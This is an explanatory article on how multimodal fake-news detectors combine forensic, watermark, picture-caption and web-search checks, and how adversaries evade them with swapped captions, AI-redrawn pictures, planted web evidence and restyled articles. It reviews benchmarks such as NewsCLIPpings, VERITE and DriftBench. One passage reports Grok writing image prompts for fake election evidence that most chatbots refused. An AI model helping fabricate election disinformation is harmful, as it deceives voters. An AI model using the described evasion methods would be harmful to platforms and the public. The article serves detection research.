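# How multimodal fake-news detectors can be fooled or misused, and how to test them

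## What a fake-news detection service does and who would want to fool it

A fake-news detection service is software that estimates whether a post is false, edited or AI-generated. The post is usually a picture with some text, and a system that judges the two together is called a multimodal detector. Social media platforms use these services to check what their users upload, while newsrooms, companies and individuals mostly check one picture at a time. The main target is disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose. However, the software has no way to determine intent, so it can judge only the content.

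People need help identifying AI-generated images more than they did a few years ago. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identified pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For generators released since 2025, they did so 54% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.

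### One post, from upload to verdict

In an invented example, a post pairs a picture of a building on fire at night with the text "Missile hits Tel Aviv an hour ago". The photograph is genuine, but it shows a fire in Saudi Arabia in 2022. The detection service separates the picture from the text, converts each into the form its models need (for the picture, typically by shrinking it to a fixed size) and runs four checks.

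One check is a forensic detector, a classifier that searches the pixels for traces of editing or AI generation. Engineers train it on large collections of genuine and generated pictures. It then gives each new picture a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning stronger signs of editing or generation. It may do worse on pictures from generators released after its training, because it learned the traces of earlier ones. The Tel Aviv post should get a low score, because nobody has altered the photograph.

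Another check looks for marks that the maker of a picture left deliberately. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes the two main types. A watermark is an invisible signal that a generator adds to its output. An encoder changes the content very slightly, and a matching decoder can later extract the signal, in robust designs even after someone has altered the file. Often the signal is only an identification number that points to a record stored elsewhere. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was edited. Unlike the unsigned data that cameras have long attached to photographs, this record can't be changed without breaking its cryptographic signature. The leading open standard for signed records is C2PA, named after an industry coalition that Microsoft helped to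 found.

Neither mark is enough to tell whether a post is true. Young and colleagues point out that a valid signature shows who vouches for a file, but the viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer. A missing mark shows even less, since nearly every older picture on the internet lacks one, including the 2022 photograph.

The service then compares the picture with the text. One common design uses a model that converts each into a list of numbers and is trained to produce similar lists when the text describes the picture. The service uses the similarity of the lists to judge whether the two match. Other services ask a vision-language model, an AI model that takes pictures and text as input and produces text, whether they match. Both designs would probably pass the Tel Aviv post, because a burning building is what one expects to see under a headline about a missile.

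The web search can catch it. A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of the picture, and a text search looks for news reports and fact-checks of the claim. A single copy from 2022 would be enough. But the search depends on what is online at the time. *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, an AFP report in Arab News, gives an example. In October 2026 a clip, probably altered with AI, carried an unfounded accusation against a Texas Senate candidate. When the watchdog NewsGuard asked three AI tools from Google and Microsoft about it, they repeated the accusation. AFP asked again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the clip, and the tools then cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said that little reliable information had existed when the tools were first asked.

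The service must now merge four signals into one score. It can add them up with fixed weights, train another model to merge them, or have a language model read the evidence and write a verdict. Adding them up can hide a serious problem. The journalist Henk van Ess compares it to a restaurant inspection in which a rat in the kitchen costs a few points for pest control and the restaurant still passes. In the Tel Aviv post, three signals are clean and one is damning, so an average would let the post through. Van Ess's own tool, Image Whisperer, therefore uses a language model to weigh the evidence. The tool, covered in PetaPixel's *This AI Image Detector Checks a Global Database of Debunked Pictures*, returns a colour: red for AI-generated, green for probably real, orange for mixed signals, and blue for a picture on which news sources conflict. For orange and blue, it sends the user to a human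 being.

Most services flag an item when its score exceeds a threshold. They may then label the post, remove it or refer it to a moderator. Where to set the threshold is a policy decision. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine posts, and no threshold can catch every fake without flagging any genuine posts unless the scores of the two groups never overlap.

### Three kinds of false post

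After immigration agents shot and killed Renee Nicole Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in early 2026, several kinds of false posts circulated within hours, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*.

Some carried photographs of other people with captions that named them as Good. These are out-of-context images, which are genuine, unedited pictures with captions that misstate what they show. A forensic detector that passes them is working correctly. Comparing the picture with the text catches only crude mismatches, such as a snow scene captioned as a beach, so detection depends almost entirely on the web search. Signed metadata can help if the camera recorded a date or place that contradicts the caption.

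A forensic detector can catch an edited picture when the altered region differs from its surroundings in noise or compression. A provenance record, if it survives, lists the edits, and a reverse image search may turn up the original. Fabricated screenshots of Good's supposed arrest records also circulated. Fakes like these are now harder to classify as edited or generated, because a forger can alter a real document or have a generator draw the whole page.

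In other posts, AI made the picture and perhaps the text as well. A generated image of Pretti on his knees, with an agent's pistol at his head, reached mainstream news media and at least one US lawmaker. The forensic detector and the watermark check matter most for these posts. Comparing picture with text is nearly useless, because a forger who generates both can make them agree. The web search finds no original, which is suspicious but also true of every new genuine photograph. Fluent text reveals little either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real outlets.

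### The services on offer in 2026

Most people encounter fake-news detection through platform labels, which they see without asking. Meta and TikTok run their own detection systems, and from January 2027 California will require large platforms to let users inspect provenance information directly, according to EIN Presswire's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

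That requirement is part of what a California State Assembly analysis calls a three-step plan to label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and show the labels online. The California AI Transparency Act began to apply in August 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), a September amendment extended it to generative AI systems of any size that the public in California can use. Providers must put a hidden disclosure into the images, video and audio their systems make, where technically feasible, and must offer a free public tool that reads it.

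Public checkers have multiplied, but their availability and accuracy vary. In August the publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies and ran 243 tests. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public tool, and among the rest only one company's tool recognised every image from its own generator. Google opened its checker, SynthID.com, to everyone on 7 October. It covers pictures from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao tools (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*), and will show no watermark for a picture from any other generator.

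Businesses can buy detection through a programming interface, which lets their own software send files and receive scores. Ben Colman, co-founder of one seller, Reality Defender, told Biometric Update that platforms do practically nothing to prevent deepfakes. That may be fair, but he has a commercial interest in the claim. Newsrooms have tools like Image Whisperer, and some had early access to Google's checker. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact had used a media version for nearly a year before the public launch.

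Finally, many people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. Full Fact has tested how well this works since February 2026. Shortly before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutrally worded question about the claim to several versions of Google's Gemini, to OpenAI's ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok said a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv. The invented post above is based on that case. All three chatbot families accepted an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. The count doesn't give an error rate, but the errors involved both generated and miscaptioned pictures.

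### The Brennan Center's test of chatbots

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran a more systematic trial on US election disinformation between February and August 2026. In the first of three parts, researchers fed six chatbots false election claims, drawing on the profiles and feeds of real election deniers, and all six rejected the claims even under pressure. The team then asked AI tools to fabricate evidence for such claims. Most chatbots refused to write one hundred image prompts, but Grok wrote them. Every tool that received the prompts produced deceptive material, including images of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo on official-looking letterhead.

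In the last part of the study, the researchers asked chatbots whether these fakes were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, Ahmed reports, even about pictures they had generated themselves. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, called the chatbots "uniformly bad" at the task in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. He said some answers tied invented scenes to real events and credited the pictures to real photographers.

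The percentages quoted from this study describe the chatbots' text answers about election claims. Half of those answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three contained a factual error. For pictures, the published accounts by Ahmed and Norden use words such as "most" and give no rate. The picture test, as Ahmed describes it, also used only fakes, so a chatbot that called every picture fake would have scored perfectly. The result shows how easily fakes get through, but not how often a chatbot would call a genuine photograph fake.

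Reading a file's metadata is a partial remedy that already exists. Norden said that after the California law took effect, Gemini was the only tested chatbot that read the metadata, and its performance improved. Its answers also became more careful, reporting what the metadata contained and advising the user to look for other sources. The Center repeated the test in October, and Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots still do not look for the labels that the law requires. Much of the failure therefore comes from chatbots not checking for this information.

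### What an adversary wants and what an adversary knows

An adversary may want either of two errors. The first is evasion, which means getting a false or generated item classed as genuine. Foreign influence operations have an obvious motive for this, and domestic spending on AI-generated political content is growing too. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (The Standard, 2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project count of 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, against $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Far from all of these are disinformation, but many don't disclose that they are AI-generated, and their makers benefit if no detection service labels them.

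Some people would also want a detector to raise a false alarm, which means classing a genuine item as false or AI-made. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake photographs of the crowd at one of her rallies. *Apocalypse later?*, Jackson and Conroy's study for the Atlantic Council, recounts that the crowd was real; thousands of people had seen it and journalists had taken their own pictures. Trump made the accusation without needing a detector, but an official-looking verdict of "AI-generated" would have made it much harder to rebut. Such verdicts do occur by accident. Google's checker flagged several apparently genuine photographs soon after its launch. Young and colleagues use the term reversal attack for making authentic content appear synthetic, or synthetic content appear authentic. An operator who lowers the threshold for flagging items to stop evasion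 also makes false alarms easier to provoke.

An adversary who knows more about the detector can do more damage. At one extreme, the adversary has a copy of the model, perhaps because the service uses a publicly released component, and can calculate which small changes to a picture will move the score most. An input changed slightly in this way to make a model misjudge it is called an adversarial example.

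More often the adversary has only the service's answers, which every public checker supplies. An exact score reveals more than a yes or no. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which an adversary uses a watermark decoder's outputs to guide the attack. They advise operators to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening a decoder to the public. This puts the makers of checkers in an awkward position because California law now requires them to open a decoder to the public.

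An attacker who has no access to the model or its answers has to guess. They can prepare a fake that fools a similar model and hope it also fools the target, or they can use ordinary alterations that most detectors handle poorly. Few people who post on a social network are this limited, because they can see whether their posts stay up. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook data engineer and whistleblower, told The Standard that spreaders of disinformation can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get through.

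### How researchers count the errors

Suppose a service judges 1,000 posts, of which 200 are false. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Genuine posts | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The true positive rate is the share of false posts that the service flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it labels false or AI-made, here 80 out of 800, or 10%. Successful evasion lowers the true positive rate, and provoked false alarms raise the false positive rate. The Brennan Center's picture test corresponds only to the top row.

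F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged posts that are false. It is twice the product of the two, divided by their sum. Precision here is 160 out of 240, or 67%, so F1 is 73%. Unlike the true and false positive rates, F1 depends on how common fakes are. If only 100 posts in 10,000 were false, the same service would flag 80 of them along with 990 genuine ones, and F1 would fall to 14%. Research datasets often contain roughly equal numbers of fake and genuine items, so F1 measured on such a dataset is a poor estimate of F1 on a platform where fakes are rare.

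AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine pictures score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 83%. If altering the files then halves every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but a service with a threshold of 0.5 goes from catching one of the two fakes to catching neither.

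## Changing only the caption, or making the picture match it

An adversary who wants to get a false post past a detector can pair a genuine photograph with a misleading caption, which takes no editing software or AI. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) cites a survey in which these out-of-context images made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers verified in 2023.

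When only the caption has been changed, a forensic detector can't identify the mismatch, because it analyzes only the photograph and gives it the same score whatever the caption says. Shalabi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Text Out-Of-Context Detection Using Synthetic Multimodal Misinformation*, describe the mismatch as one of meaning, whereas deepfake detectors look for faults in the signal. Checking the text alone may not help either. If a flood hit Houston last night, a caption saying so is true, but pairing it with a photograph from somewhere else is misleading.

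### How a service compares a picture with its caption

Many services and research systems use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP has one encoder that turns pictures into vectors, or lists of numbers, and another that does the same for text. The two vectors point in similar directions when the picture and the text match.

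To compare a new picture with a new caption, the service encodes the picture as v and the caption as t. It then computes their cosine similarity:

s = v·t / (|v||t|)

Here v·t is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Low similarity is the suspicious outcome, so the service flags a pair when s falls below a cut-off. (Using 1 − s as the score turns this into an ordinary threshold.)

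In an invented example, a photograph from January 2011 shows a flooded street in Brisbane. The vector v = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, represents the photograph. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but three are enough here to compare the photograph with three captions.

| Caption | t | v·t | Product of the lengths | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Houston under water after last night's storm" (false) | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 25 | 0.96 |
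| "Flooded street in Brisbane, January 2011" (true) | (2, 2, 1) | 14 | 15 | 0.93 |
| "Fans celebrate cup final victory" (false) | (0, 3, 4) | 12 | 25 | 0.48 |

A cut-off of 0.7 flags the football caption and passes both flood captions. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because at 0.95 the service would flag the true flood caption and still pass the false one.

The example is realistic. *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) used CLIP to search a news archive for a picture to go with a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the earthquake and tsunami, and CLIP returned a picture of a flood in New York. A picture of brown water and stranded cars fits any flood caption, and nothing in it shows that the flood happened "last night". A street sign or a famous building can sometimes reveal the location, but many news pictures contain neither. *SNIFFER* (Qi, Yan and colleagues,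 2024) gives the example of close-up portraits of politicians at a lectern, which look much the same from one event to the next.

As with the Tel Aviv post, only evidence of date and place exposes the Houston post. This could be a 2011 news page with the same photograph or a signed, dated camera record. Without such evidence, the service has only the similarity score, which favours the false caption.

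### What the training data taught the detectors

Real out-of-context posts are too scarce to train a model on, so researchers create artificial ones. The way they create these examples has largely determined what detectors trained on them can catch.

*COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) collects 200,000 pictures with 450,000 captions, mostly from news websites. Its model finds the objects in a picture and scores each against a caption. It learns to score the picture's own caption above one drawn at random from another picture. To judge a post, it needs the picture and two captions from different sources. If both captions match the same object but differ in meaning, the model flags the picture as used out of context. It classified 85% of 1,700 test items correctly.

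A detection service using this design needs somebody to have already found the picture with another caption, and the model can't determine which of the two captions is false. The researchers also replaced names and places with generic words, such as "location" for "Granby". This helped raise accuracy on their test from 74% to 85%, but it can make a caption about Brisbane and one about Houston read the same.

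Random swaps also produce easy training examples. Singh and Aneja (2024) object in *NewsCaption* that randomly chosen captions don't represent real out-of-context posts, because they don't fit the picture. Luo and her co-authors measured how easy such pairs are to spot by giving CLIP a news caption, its true picture and four random ones. CLIP picked the true picture 97.39% of the time, without any special training on news. A detector trained only on such examples learns to catch mismatches like the football caption on the flood photograph, which few forgers would use.

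Luo and colleagues tried to make the swaps convincing in their NewsCLIPpings dataset. They started from genuine picture and caption pairs published by the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. For each caption, they searched for a picture from another story, at least 30 days apart. They looked for pictures that matched the caption's content, came with a similar caption, showed the same person elsewhere or showed the same kind of scene. They then discarded the easiest cases until CLIP, choosing between the true picture and the substitute, was right exactly half the time. Each caption appears once with its own picture and once with a wrong one, so a detector can't tell the pairs apart from the text alone. A CLIP-based classifier they trained for the task was right about 60% of the time on the mixed test set, where guessing gives 50%.

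NewsCLIPpings became the standard test, and papers such as *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) still use it. Later detectors score around 90% on it. But all its false posts pair a professional news photograph with a true caption from another news story, whereas someone who wants to deceive usually writes a new caption.

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *VERITE*, tested what difference it makes to change only the caption or to make the picture match it. They first checked whether existing tests required a model to use both the picture and the text, and found two that didn't. On the COSMOS test items, a model that read only the text scored 72.6%, while versions that also received the picture scored 66.9% and 61.8%. On a widely used set of Twitter posts, a model that saw only the picture scored 83.7% and beat every model that also read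 the text. One model that received both labelled a picture true with each of three different captions, so it was ignoring the text.

The reasons lie in how people assembled the data. In a sample of COSMOS items, about 41% paired a false claim with a decorative picture, so all the useful information was in the text. Many of the Twitter pictures were edited, so the text hardly mattered. Luo and colleagues had found a similar flaw in TamperedNews, an earlier dataset whose makers swapped names in news articles. On one subset, a model that read only the names picked the right article for a picture 96% of the time, while the original system, which also used the pictures, did so 76% of the time. A high score on such a test doesn't show that a detector can compare a picture with its text.

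Papadopoulos and colleagues built their benchmark, VERITE, from 1,000 picture-caption pairs collected from Snopes and Reuters fact-checks. Of these, 338 are true, 338 attach a false caption to a genuine picture, and 324 attach a true caption to a picture from a different event. They removed words such as "allegedly" and gave true and false captions the same phrasing. Each fact-checked picture appears with a true and a false caption, and nearly every true caption also appears with a wrong picture. A model given only the picture or only the caption therefore gets the same item under both labels.

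Scores fell sharply. The best model put 52.1% of the items in the right one of the three groups, where guessing gives 33%. It recognised 52% of the wrong pictures but only 33% of the false captions. Training data explains part of this gap. A model trained on one portion of NewsCLIPpings scored 84.3% on held-out items from the same portion. On VERITE it scored 72.0% at telling true pairs from pairs with the wrong picture, but only 54.6% at telling true pairs from pairs with a false caption, where guessing gives 50%. The invented Houston post is a false caption of this kind. None of these models could search the web, though, so VERITE's results show the limits of comparing picture with text, not those of a complete service.

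### Recovering the true context first

Human fact-checkers start with the picture's origin: where it was taken, when and by whom. Two research systems try to automate that work.

SNIFFER adapts InstructBLIP, a general vision-language model. Qi and colleagues first trained it on news captions, so that it would use people's names instead of "a man", and then on about 35,000 false pairs from NewsCLIPpings and as many true ones. GPT-4 had written explanations of the mismatches in the false pairs. SNIFFER runs an internal and an external check on each post. In the internal check, a Google tool names the people and things in the picture, and the model compares them with the caption. In the external check, a reverse image search retrieves text from pages that carry the picture, and a language model judges whether that text supports the caption. The language model then uses both results to write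 a verdict with an explanation.

The caption of one test post named the politician Nick Clegg and two colleagues. SNIFFER identified the man in the picture as the tennis player Tim Henman, and the search returned pages about another tennis player's funeral. SNIFFER flagged the post, but GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, accepted it.

On NewsCLIPpings, SNIFFER was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 66.0% for a CLIP classifier. InstructBLIP without the extra training scored 47.4% and caught only 4.6% of the false pairs, because it accepted almost everything. The web search contributed little, since SNIFFER still reached 88.2% without the retrieved text. Fewer than 60% of the items had any such text, although every picture came from a major news outlet. A version that relied on the retrieved text alone caught 92.9% of false pairs but accepted only 76.0% of true ones, partly because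 it judged true stories false when they had no supporting pages.

Qi and colleagues also showed SNIFFER's explanations to ten people, who changed their minds in 87% of the cases where they had first believed a false item. All 20 items were false, so the study can't show whether a wrong explanation would be just as persuasive. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment with a chatbot modelled on SNIFFER.

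COVE, built by Tonglet and colleagues, first reconstructs the picture's context and then judges the caption, whereas SNIFFER does both together. The context has seven items: source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. COVE gathers captions from web pages that show the same picture, looks for matching people and places in Wikipedia, and has a vision-language model describe the scene. A language model, Llama 3, fills in each item from this evidence or marks it "Unknown". If the date is missing but the place and event are known, COVE searches Wikipedia for the date, and it can recover a missing place in the same way. For the flood photograph, a successful run would produce "Brisbane" and "January 2011", and the Houston caption would contradict both.

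Tonglet and colleagues compared COVE with SNIFFER and with RED-DOT and AITR, two detectors that also use retrieved evidence. They tested them on NewsCLIPpings and on 5Pils-OOC, a set of real cases. 5Pils-OOC has 624 pictures that fact-checking organisations had investigated, many from India and Ethiopia, each with one true and one false caption. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on either test.

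| Detector | Accuracy on NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy on real cases | False captions caught (real cases) | True captions accepted (real cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 42.8% |
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 23.9% | 81.4% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 26.1% | 86.4% |
| COVE | 86.7% | 58.2% | 83.3% | 33.0% |
| COVE, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 92.1% | 99.7% |

On real cases, every detector performed close to chance. SNIFFER and AITR missed about three-quarters of the false captions. COVE caught most of them but also flagged two-thirds of the true captions, which would make it useless as an automatic filter. A version of COVE with a different final classifier was more balanced, catching 65.9% of false captions and accepting 47.6% of true ones, but its accuracy was slightly lower. RED-DOT and AITR had also learned the shortcut of calling a caption out of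 context whenever the search returned captions from other web pages.

When the researchers gave COVE the context that fact-checkers had established, it judged 95.9% of the real cases correctly (last row of the table). The true captions were bound to agree with that context, because GPT-4 had written them from it, so the 92.1% of false captions caught is better evidence that the language model can compare a caption with known facts. The difficulty seems to be finding those facts, which COVE often failed to do. Its score for dates, which shrinks with the distance in years from the right answer, was 41.5 on NewsCLIPpings and 7.0 on the real cases.

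This had several causes. The real pictures were of lower quality than agency photographs, and the pages about them included text in Amharic, Arabic, Hindi and Telugu. In a sample of COVE's errors on the real cases, a third came from irrelevant Wikipedia entries, a problem that was worst for African and South Asian scenes. To treat all the detectors equally, the researchers also supplied only the titles of the retrieved pages, leaving out the publication dates that would expose an old photograph. A service that reads those dates might do better, but the experiment can't show by how much.

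Recovering a picture's context also helps people judge new captions. Tonglet and colleagues asked six students to judge 90 new captions for 30 pictures, first without help and then with output that a system had produced for an older false caption of the same picture. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 60.0% for the three students who received SNIFFER's explanations, and from 34.4% to 85.6% for the three who received COVE's context. The pictures came from the easier NewsCLIPpings set, and the system had judged the older caption correctly in every case, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice. Still, users can check the next false caption against a context such as "Brisbane, January 2011", which they can't do with a bare score.

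### Making the picture match: the DriftBench test

SNIFFER and COVE both depend on earlier copies of the picture, but a picture that a generator has just made, or redrawn from an existing photograph, has none. In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how detectors perform in that situation using DriftBench, a benchmark of 16,000 news items.

The researchers took 2,000 true and 2,000 false items from NewsCLIPpings and used AI to make three variants of each group. GPT-4o reworded captions or invented false stories, and FLUX.1, an open-source family of image generators, redrew photographs or illustrated the invented stories. The true items received a redrawn picture, a reworded caption or both. The false items received a redrawn picture with the mismatched caption, an invented story with the original picture, or an invented story with a picture generated to match.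 Including the unaltered items, there were eight groups of 2,000. The researchers ran a new web search for each item, so the evidence could change along with the post. Three graduate students judged that 98.6% of the altered true items in a sample kept their original meaning.

The test covered six detectors. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-VL are general vision-language models, which received each post and titles of web pages about the picture. SNIFFER, CMIE and LEMMA are specialised systems. CMIE looks for deeper links between picture and text and filters out irrelevant evidence, and LEMMA writes its own search queries.

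The headline result, an average fall in F1 of "14.8%", is in percentage points. The six detectors' average F1 fell from 83.2% to 68.4%, a relative loss of about 18%. The result covers only one of the alterations, redrawing the picture while keeping the caption.

Rewording true captions changed the share of true items accepted by less than two points for five of the six detectors. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share fell from 89.2% to 83.7%. Redrawing the picture did far more damage, according to the published version's results. Rewriting a whole article is a separate attack, covered in its own section.

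| Detector | True items accepted, original picture | True items accepted, redrawn picture | False items caught, original picture | False items caught, redrawn picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% | 35.7% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.2% | 53.5% | 87.5% | 91.4% |
| Qwen-VL | 91.1% | 62.7% | 56.3% | 64.7% |
| CMIE | 93.6% | 72.8% | 88.2% | 72.1% |
| SNIFFER | 93.2% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 71.1% |
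| LEMMA | 92.8% | 83.1% | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The general models wrongly flagged many more true items as false. GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate rose from 24.4% to 64.3%, while it caught slightly more of the false items. The specialised systems kept more of their accuracy on true items but lost some on false ones. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the redrawn pictures, which can change what the model perceives and lead the web search to different or irrelevant pages. Accuracy generally fell more when the new evidence differed more from the original.

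In one example of both effects, a true caption described a 27-year-old, famous for his partying, who was returning to Afghanistan. With the original photograph, the page titles identified the man as Prince Harry, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the post. With the redrawn picture, it labeled the post misinformation, on the grounds that the picture showed a soldier in an Apache helicopter and the caption mentioned no helicopter.

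These verdicts may not all have been mistakes. A redrawn news photograph has the same general meaning as the original, but it no longer records the event, and the face in it may not be the same person's. A newsroom would probably want a service to flag it as AI-made. But the detectors were instructed to judge only whether the picture and text together were misinformation. Their stated reasons could also be wrong even when a warning was deserved, as in the helicopter example. The table therefore shows how fragile the comparison of picture, text and web evidence is, but not how often these detectors reject genuine photographs that nobody has redrawn.

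The pattern was the opposite for invented stories with matching pictures. SNIFFER caught 17.9% of them, CMIE 23.1% and LEMMA 25.5%, so each labelled roughly three-quarters or more of them real. The general models did better, with 45.7% for Qwen-VL, 64.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 75.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures come from an appendix to the 2025 preprint, where the row is labelled as a redrawn picture with a reworded caption. The benchmark has no false items of that kind, so the row presumably covers the invented stories.

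Li and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures fit the invented text too well, which misled detectors that look for a mismatch. That is plausible, since each picture was generated from the story. The instructions may also have contributed, because they defined a fake as an item with misinformation between the image and the text, and an invented story with a faithful illustration has no such conflict. The test included no forensic detector or watermark check, so the low figures apply only to the comparison stage, not to a whole service.

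The preprint also tests evidence pollution, in which an adversary plants false pages for the search to find. The main-text table can't isolate the effect of this planted evidence because its "polluted" accuracies repeat those for redrawn pictures. In both the preprint's appendix and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, adding planted evidence lowers GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on items with redrawn pictures from 64.4% to 44.6%.

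The detectors in DriftBench are now old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger models, so current systems may not show drops of the same size. But the underlying weakness still existed in 2026, as Grok's mistake about the Saudi fire video shows.

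## Rewriting the article, the claim or the comments

Many false posts carry or link to a whole article, and a service may run a classifier on that text alone. An article gives the classifier more text to analyze than a caption does, but it also gives an adversary more to change. Rewording true captions lowered the scores of most DriftBench detectors by less than two points. Rewriting articles can cause a much larger drop for a classifier that uses only the article text.

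### What a text classifier learns

Engineers usually start with a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already learned general patterns of English, and train it further on articles that people have labelled true or false. The resulting classifier learns to predict the labels from any feature that tends to accompany them, without checking facts. In the common datasets, true stories come mostly from established news outlets and false ones from unreliable sites, so tone, vocabulary and phrasing typical of each kind of source help predict the label. Names can also help. If a politician appears mostly in false training stories, the classifier may flag a true story because it mentions that politician.

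In an invented example, a false story accuses officials of hiding damage to a sound dam. A hoax site might write, "They KNEW the dam was cracking and let a whole town SLEEP under it!" Rewritten in the style of a respected newspaper, the sentence becomes, "Officials knew that the dam was cracking and did not warn residents of the town below." This version makes the same false accusation without the capitals, exclamation mark or outrage. A detector can't tell from the wording that the dam is sound, so it would need an inspection report or other outside evidence.

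Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured how readily classifiers rely on such cues. They used a language model to give items from 16 datasets a chosen sentiment, tone or vocabulary, and they switched the label that went with each cue between training and testing. For instance, if false items were mostly informal in training, they were mostly formal in the test. BERT's average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 8.8% when the cue was tone and to 7.0% when it was vocabulary, because following the cue now gave the wrong answer nearly every time.

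These figures show that classifiers will use style when it predicts the label, but not how much accuracy they would lose in practice, because real news never reverses its style so completely. The researchers also asked two language models for a verdict without training them on labelled news. The models' accuracy fell by at most about six points, but it was only 54% and 59% on the original items, so it had little room to fall.

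### False stories in newspaper style

*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) tested 13 detectors on restyled articles. The articles came from PolitiFact (politics), GossipCop (celebrity news) and LUN, which contrasts reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. GPT-3.5 rewrote the false test articles in the style of CNN and the true ones in the style of the National Enquirer, a US tabloid. The researchers compared each detector's F1, averaged over the true and false classes, on the original and rewritten articles.

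After the articles were restyled, the score of RoBERTa, trained on each collection, fell from 87.4% to 76.2% on PolitiFact, from 74.1% to 71.0% on GossipCop and from 82.1% to 52.5% on LUN. The largest loss, 38 points, was also on LUN, by the general language model LLaMA2-13B. Satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style, which probably made style an especially useful cue in that collection. RoBERTa flagged one LUN article that falsely promoted cannabis oil as a cancer treatment, but did not flag two restyled versions of it. The experiment restyled true articles as well as false ones, so the losses include both false articles that escaped detection and true articles that were wrongly flagged. A forger who rewrites only false stories would cause only the first kind of error.

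The researchers' defence, SheepDog, trains on each article together with two rewritings, one in a sober tone and one in a lurid tone. The training penalises differences between the classifier's verdicts on the original and the rewritings. Under the same attack, SheepDog scored 81.0%, 74.5% and 85.6% on the three collections. On unaltered articles, it matched the best competitors on PolitiFact and GossipCop and beat them on LUN, with 93.0%. LUN's test articles come from publishers absent from its training set, so a classifier that has learned publishers' styles is at a disadvantage there even without an attack.

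SheepDog had not trained on the publisher styles used in the attack. However, GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attacks, and a sober tone is close to CNN's style. The test was therefore easier than one with an unfamiliar rewriter.

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) found that detectors also respond to emotion, and tend to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake. Their defence, AdSent, has a language model rewrite every article in a neutral tone before classification, which adds a language-model call to each check.

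### Training on the worst rewriting

A detector made to resist one kind of rewriting may still fail on another. *MANTIS* (2026) therefore rewrites articles along three dimensions, in two directions each. A language model makes the article read more like a mainstream newspaper or a tabloid, makes it neutral or more emotional, and frames it as public information or as a bid for attention and shares. GPT-5-mini wrote the English versions and was told to keep the claims and add no facts or sources. Two people checked 60 rewritings, including some in Chinese, and agreed that 58 preserved the claims.

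Changes to style, emotion and framing cause errors on different articles. On GossipCop, the developers counted the articles that Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, had judged correctly but got wrong after exactly one kind of change. There were 41 such articles for style, 42 for emotion and 82 for framing.

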